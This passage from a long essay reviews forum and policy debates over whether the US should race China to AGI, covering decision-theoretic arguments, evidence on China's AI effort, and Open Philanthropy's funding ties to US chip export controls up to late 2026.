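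Lovely did not rule out that China was racing. One commenter welcomed the article but thought a 2017 document was almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that mistakes about product names did not make AGI less important. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself informative. The failure is only weak evidence about China, since the commissioners may not have looked hard, but it is better evidence about Washington, where they were willing to propose a crash programme without showing that China had one.

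Technology companies did more than forum writers to spread this story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings while seeking military partnerships and lighter regulation. Futerman may therefore have overestimated both the harm one essay could do and the good safety researchers could do by telling a different story.

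### What the winner does next

In a comment on Lovely's article, the essayist Gwern asked supporters of racing what they would do after they won. He later published the comment on his own site as *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. In his scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, whose leaders then know that it is possible and begin a crash programme. The United States could try to sabotage that programme by hacking, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up.

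Gwern doubted that a government would choose any of the drastic options. He recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had wanted to bomb the Soviet Union. This might in theory have preserved America's nuclear monopoly, but it was never going to happen, and the Soviet Union then built its own bomb. Gwern also thought that asking the AGI for a solution wouldn't help if the only solutions were ones that people had already refused to carry out.

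A rival's response also reduces q in the break-even formula. If American racing provokes China, and therefore lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by only 5 percentage points instead of 20, racing becomes a bad bet once it raises the risk of losing control by 1.5 points instead of 6.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei's answer to Gwern was to use the lead to bargain. But a country can dictate terms only if it is very far ahead. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, pointed out in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) that the United States had been far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A large but indecisive lead in AI might produce another Cold War, with more dangerous weapons on both sides.

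Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed racing, sided with Aschenbrenner on this point. In his response to *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leader's advantage would grow unless someone stole its models, and that superintelligence could probably overcome nuclear weapons. If so, a one-year lead might be enough to win permanently. That would not resolve Gwern's doubt about whether a government would use its advantage.

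### Whether the rivals could agree

Mowshowitz disagreed with Aschenbrenner most about alignment, which he thought was much harder than Aschenbrenner did. He also objected that Aschenbrenner treated China's choices as fixed. If officials in Washington assume that China will break any agreement, they will see no point in making one. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way, and each government will then take the other's racing as proof that it was right.

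He traced the mistake to causal decision theory, in which people judge a choice by what it causes and take everyone else's choices as given. He preferred functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a way of reasoning that others may share or predict. Someone using it would ask what happens if both governments reason the same way, and may see that both would do better by holding back.

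This helps only if the two governments do reason alike or can predict each other. Mowshowitz put the chance that no good deal existed at about 60%, and raised the chance of ending up without one to about 80% to allow for governments failing to recognise a good deal. But he thought there was at least a 50% chance that an agreement could hold in theory, partly because the largest AI projects need so much computing equipment that they would be hard to hide.

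A commenter named Akash asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation and support an entente. Akash thought that if there were strong evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible and had worse safety plans than the Americans, the only options would be to try to build it first or hope that China changed its mind.

Tegmark replied that either country could stop without an agreement. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party had no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that could overthrow it, and that the American government was in the same position. Once each had banned uncontrollable AGI at home, they would have a shared reason to impose the ban on everyone else. He did not say what evidence would change his mind.

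His answer works if both governments believe that AGI is very likely to escape control. Another commenter objected that governments that are less sure might accept some risk of losing control to avoid defeat by the other, and might regulate consumer products while their militaries pursue AGI in secret. They would then need a way to check on each other, which a third commenter expected to be much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons.

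Grace had some evidence that countries can hold back from a technology without a treaty. Few countries pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though these might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a man who had edited babies' genes. These examples are encouraging, but neither technology offered the prospect of military supremacy within a few years.

Someone can accept that racing might be necessary without welcoming it. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* said that, with carefully chosen assumptions, one could construct a "sloppy" argument for racing if coordination was unavailable. But it said supporters of racing lacked any sense that this would be a terrible position to be in, and that they should be trying to get out of it.

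### Did China race?

Gwern had assumed that only America was racing. He relied on the impressions of the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently visited China, and concluded that "There is no race." Larks (2024) reposted Gwern's comment to the EA Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and a reader compared it with Hsu's podcast. Hsu had described national plans to build data centres, produce the chips for them and keep up with developments in AI. He later clarified that the government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier, including in AGI. This is a serious effort to keep up, though not a crash programme to finish first.

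DeepSeek released R1 two months later. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Why were we wrong about China and AI*, collected statements that later looked wrong and accused the community of refusing to learn from them. One writer had claimed that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing over AGI. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, had seen no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that his remark was two years old and the world had changed, and he compared himself to someone criticized in 2008 for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. Even if his remark was accurate when he made it, it would have been a poor basis for predicting what China would do next. The post's author suspected that people had used such beliefs to argue for a pause.

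In the same thread, Lovely conceded that Gwern's claim about China's lack of interest and investment had not held up well. He thought DeepSeek had made the Chinese government more interested in AGI, but he saw no evidence that China was racing towards it. He would look for something dramatic, such as the state concentrating a large share of the country's AI computing power in projects it owned or contracted. By that standard, the United States was not racing either, although some of its companies were. The post's author thought this was a disagreement over words, because Chinese laboratories had caught up without such a project.

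In March 2026 Jamie Harris published *How did Leopold do?*, a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions. The AI system Claude largely wrote the review, using web searches. According to the review, competition between the US and China had intensified as Aschenbrenner expected, and he had been right about China's 7-nanometre chips, its electricity supply and its spying. But he had not foreseen how much Chinese companies would innovate independently, or how well open models, which anyone can download, would do.

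Commenters on *How did Leopold do?* disagreed about whether the US and China were in an AI race. One saw no sign of an arms race. Another, JoshYou, thought Chinese companies looked much more competitive than in 2024 but found little or no evidence of a national push for AGI. Their spending seemed tiny compared with that of American companies. To help Huawei, the Chinese government was also discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have bought.

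*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) called Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models would fade his clearest mistake. In a comment on Harris's review, its author put DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models about three to six months behind the frontier. The sceptics seem to have been right that China had no crash programme, but many of them underestimated what it could do without one. With a rival that close behind, the winner in Gwern's scenario would have less time to act. But if Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

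## Export controls and Open Philanthropy's policy funding

The third group in the debate wanted to restrict China's supply of advanced chips without speeding up American AI. The US government adopted such restrictions in October 2022, before most of the forum debate began. Forum users later argued over whether effective altruists had helped bring about the restrictions and whether the restrictions made a race more likely.

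### Slowing one side only

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The October 2022 rules required companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. They also covered many products that foreign companies make with American technology. The US government justified the rules by pointing to China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles and to monitor its citizens.

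For people who feared losing control of AI, export controls had an advantage over a crash programme. One EA Forum commenter recalled that some people who worked on the controls liked that they set China back without bringing America much closer to AGI. In the break-even formula, q × C > p × M, q is positive because the controls make a Chinese lead less likely, and p is close to zero because they do not directly raise the risk of losing control. Even a small reduction in the chance of a Chinese lead would then justify them.

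Export controls could still raise p indirectly. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, the chips China does not get may go to American companies, which could then develop AI faster. China might also work harder on its own chips or become less willing to negotiate.

Even if supporters of the controls argued only for slowing China, politicians might also combine the controls with measures to speed up American AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. As Transformer recounts, it also wanted more federal money for AI research and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

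### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy became part of this debate because it funded several organisations that advised the US government on AI. The largest grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder gave $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. The founding grant paid for analysis and advice on technology and security, beginning with AI. CSET planned to track developments abroad, brief officials and train people for policy jobs.

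CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He later became president of the think tank RAND, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND money to spend at his discretion. The first gift, $5.5 million in April 2023, launched a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. A gift of $10.5 million that October, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, supported the same kinds of work, along with RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies.

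In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million for training and research. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, for the same four uses as the October 2023 gift. These four gifts total $21 million. Open Philanthropy also made at least two other gifts to RAND, of $6 million and $5 million.

Open Philanthropy also spent $2,869,940 on a fellowship in 2022. The program gave 15 people policy training and mentors, and matched them with organisations where they would work full-time on AI or biosecurity policy. One fellow went to CSET and another to the Pentagon's policy office. None went to the White House or the Commerce Department, which issues the chip rules.

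The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, took over the fellowship. By the time Politico published its investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in 2023, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators closest to the Senate majority leader on AI legislation.

### Whether the funder sought the controls

The payments are public record, and there is good evidence that people from the funded organisations helped shape the controls. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny and Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team. Matheny had urged Congress in September 2020 to work with other countries to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and he worked at the White House in 2021 and 2022. Saif Khan, who had repeatedly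 argued for such controls while at CSET, joined the National Security Council in April 2021.

Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the journalism centre where the article's author was a resident. Despite this conflict of interest, which might tempt it to play down the funder's role, Transformer listed CSET and RAND among the groups that appeared to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and reported who funded them.

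It is harder to tell how much difference these people made. Matheny was a senior intelligence official before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission that recommended tighter controls. The Biden administration might have adopted something similar without CSET.

The evidence that Open Philanthropy itself wanted the controls is much weaker. Its descriptions of these grants do not mention export controls, and the RAND gifts came too late to pay for work on the original rules. When it founded CSET, Open Philanthropy complained that national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority". It warned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and cause the government to regulate too early.

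Still, a funder can influence policy by choosing people whose judgement it trusts. Open Philanthropy said that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, and it funded him again at RAND after the export controls took effect. It evidently did not see the controls as a reason to stop backing him, but this does not show that it had asked for them.

CSET told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview.

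Critics also pointed to Open Philanthropy's financial ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook cofounder who provided most of Open Philanthropy's funds, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the grants to CSET and RAND, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Open Philanthropy denied that financial interests motivated it or its grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. CSET was also founded two years before Anthropic, which counts against a financial motive for founding it.

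### Did the controls encourage a race?

EA Forum users began to dispute the export controls in November 2024, when the congressional commission proposed its "Manhattan Project-like" programme. Commenters on a post by Ben West discussed whether the proposal showed that Washington had ignored effective altruists or listened to some of them. One commenter called the controls a central example of hawkishness towards China and a plausible precursor to the commission's report.

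Another commenter, by contrast, remembered CSET's early research as debunking exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, partly because the people involved thought false fears in Washington were making an arms race more likely. The commenter considered the export controls more ambiguous than the rest of CSET's work. They accepted that some supporters might have wanted overwhelming dominance over China, but said those people did not want to achieve it by investing heavily in AI.

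The two accounts are compatible. CSET could correct exaggerated fears of China while some of its staff argued for keeping China behind. But Chinese officials would have found it hard to see the restraint that appealed to these supporters, and they had little reason to care whether the Americans who wanted to deny them chips also wanted to slow AI development at home.

In a Forum thread about the commission's proposal, one commenter argued that the controls were enough to start an arms race. They called the controls a declaration of hostility that forces the two economies apart, leaving both countries with less to lose from a race. The commenter thought nobody who wanted to prevent a race could have chosen a worse policy, and concluded that AI policy people who backed the controls must find one acceptable. Another participant questioned this use of "arms race", which usually means that countries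 are rapidly building up weapons.

The point about dependence is reasonable, but the conclusion about motives does not follow, because someone could support controls to deny China's military better computers, or to gain time for an agreement, without wanting America to build AGI quickly. Whether the policy provokes China is a separate question from what its supporters intended.

In a Forum essay from early 2025, a student of international relations argued that export controls and cooperation could coexist. The United States had kept military technology from the Soviet Union, the student noted, while the two countries traded and, in 1975, flew a joint space mission. Since 1985 the Australia Group, a club of exporting countries, has restricted materials that could be used in chemical and biological weapons without ending ordinary trade. The student wanted controls aimed at the most dangerous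 AI capabilities, along with joint safety research and chips that would let each side check what the other was doing.

The essay's author also thought that scarce chips may have pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently and to build suppliers that America cannot monitor. In the author's view, the controls might have hastened DeepSeek's R1 and done more harm than good for safety, even if they had seemed sensible at the time.

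The Cold War examples are only partly reassuring, because an enormous nuclear arms race was going on at the same time. They show that restrictions need not end all contact, but not that restrictions do no harm. A more relevant example is that China signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit about a year after the controls began. In May 2026, Transformer cited a report that the two governments were considering official talks about AI.

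How officials describe their aims may also matter. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Governments might therefore limit the diplomatic damage from the controls by explaining them differently, although China would still lose the chips.

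### Who was responsible

Some effective altruists felt guilty about the commission's proposal. One wrote about crying over it all day and believed the movement had contributed to it through Aschenbrenner's essay and earlier work. Another did not feel responsible and compared blaming the whole movement to blaming every physicist of the 1930s for the atomic bomb.

One person checked the commission's witness list and found only one organisation close to effective altruism, CSET, with two testimonies. They skimmed both, which seemed vaguely favourable to an arms race but did not clearly call for one. This is thin evidence of direct influence, though influence through private advice or published essays is still possible.

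Someone quoted a Scott Alexander essay as a possible example of such influence. Alexander called China the biggest problem when explaining why AI safety advocates did not simply fight the AI companies, and asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI, Facebook or China to reach superintelligence first. He also hinted that a deal with China might be easier than solving alignment, which is a reason not to race. But a commenter thought a policy official could easily miss the hint and end up agreeing with the commission.

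One critic made the broader accusation that the AI safety movement had spent years telling people that superintelligence was coming soon and would be immensely powerful. The critic wrote that the movement should not have been surprised when some of those people ignored its warnings and decided to build superintelligence first. Another person replied that the movement's claim about superintelligence seemed true and that the alternative was to lie. They added that many in the movement had argued for keeping quiet about AI's power, so not everyone was equally to blame.

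The charge about the chip controls is the easiest of these to investigate, because specific people asked for a specific policy and then worked for the administration that adopted it. It is much harder to establish whether years of public warnings led to one recommendation by a commission.

### Forum users and policy staff

In the argument under West's post, one commenter suggested that most Forum users, and most effective altruists the commenter knew, thought arms races were bad, while effective altruists in policy jobs and at AI companies were more willing to accept one.

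Commenters offered several explanations. One was that founders of AGI companies are self-selected, since they must already believe that building AGI is right. Another was that power might corrupt people. Policy staff might also gradually become more hawkish, because people in Washington may lose influence if they say that AI will be extremely powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China. Another commenter thought forum opinion had changed more than policy opinion, and remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream view just before ChatGPT appeared. Someone else did not remember this.

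The difference could also come from a judgement about values. One commenter thought racing would be wrong even if there were only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. But according to another comment, some policy people seem to think that an AI loyal to China's values would be about as bad as one that nobody controlled. On that view, C equals M in the break-even formula, and a 5% danger may be worth accepting to prevent a more likely Chinese victory. The commenter considered this view unreasonable, because China's values presumably include people existing and mostly having good lives.

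All of this evidence is anecdotal, drawn from people's memories, their acquaintances and impressions from a conference in Las Vegas. Nobody surveyed policy staff. A later poll of EA Forum users received 39 votes. About 60% wanted AGI never to be built, or wanted a pause immediately or once AI reached some threshold, and only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. This fits the description of forum opinion, but the sample is tiny. A critic also noted that it didn't include any large donors or anyone representing Open Philanthropy.

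In a 2025 LessWrong post, Max Tegmark described a similar split in the AI safety community between people who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and people who oppose racing to it at all. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, as had many opponents of racing. Tegmark said he had personally offered a 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none had signed.

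He thought the people willing to race tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while their opponents wanted binding safety standards like those for medicines. An EA Forum user who shared the post concluded that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence was on the racing side.

Tegmark's division does not clearly account for people who want to restrict China's access to chips but do not want America to speed up. Export controls are binding law, yet many of their supporters also want America to win the AI race. Amodei no longer fits neatly into the division either, because he now calls for laws that would slow his own company.

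### Where chip policy stands

Since 2025 the Trump administration has loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2026 it began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and imposed a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

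In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then grew, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

But the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

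China's refusal to buy more American chips weakens one argument for selling them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. By late 2026 China was limiting its purchases even though its companies needed more computing power. This gives some support to the warning that export controls would drive China towards its own suppliers, though China might have wanted independence anyway. It also suggests that relaxing the controls will not necessarily restore China's dependence on American chips.

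On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China.

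According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until January 2027. It also formally repealed most of a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

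The new rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary considered these countries unusually likely to let chips reach other places. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries such as China to train advanced AI models.

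That is close to what the controls' supporters on the forums wanted, but the same administration is also trying to speed up American AI. Its 2025 plan called for removing regulations and building AI infrastructure faster. The controls may still reduce the chance of a Chinese lead, but they are now part of a policy that also raises p in the break-even formula.

The controls may become even stricter. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned after Trump intervened, still defends selling chips to China. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected his return to increase support for restrictions in both parties. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's decision to license them, according to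 MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.
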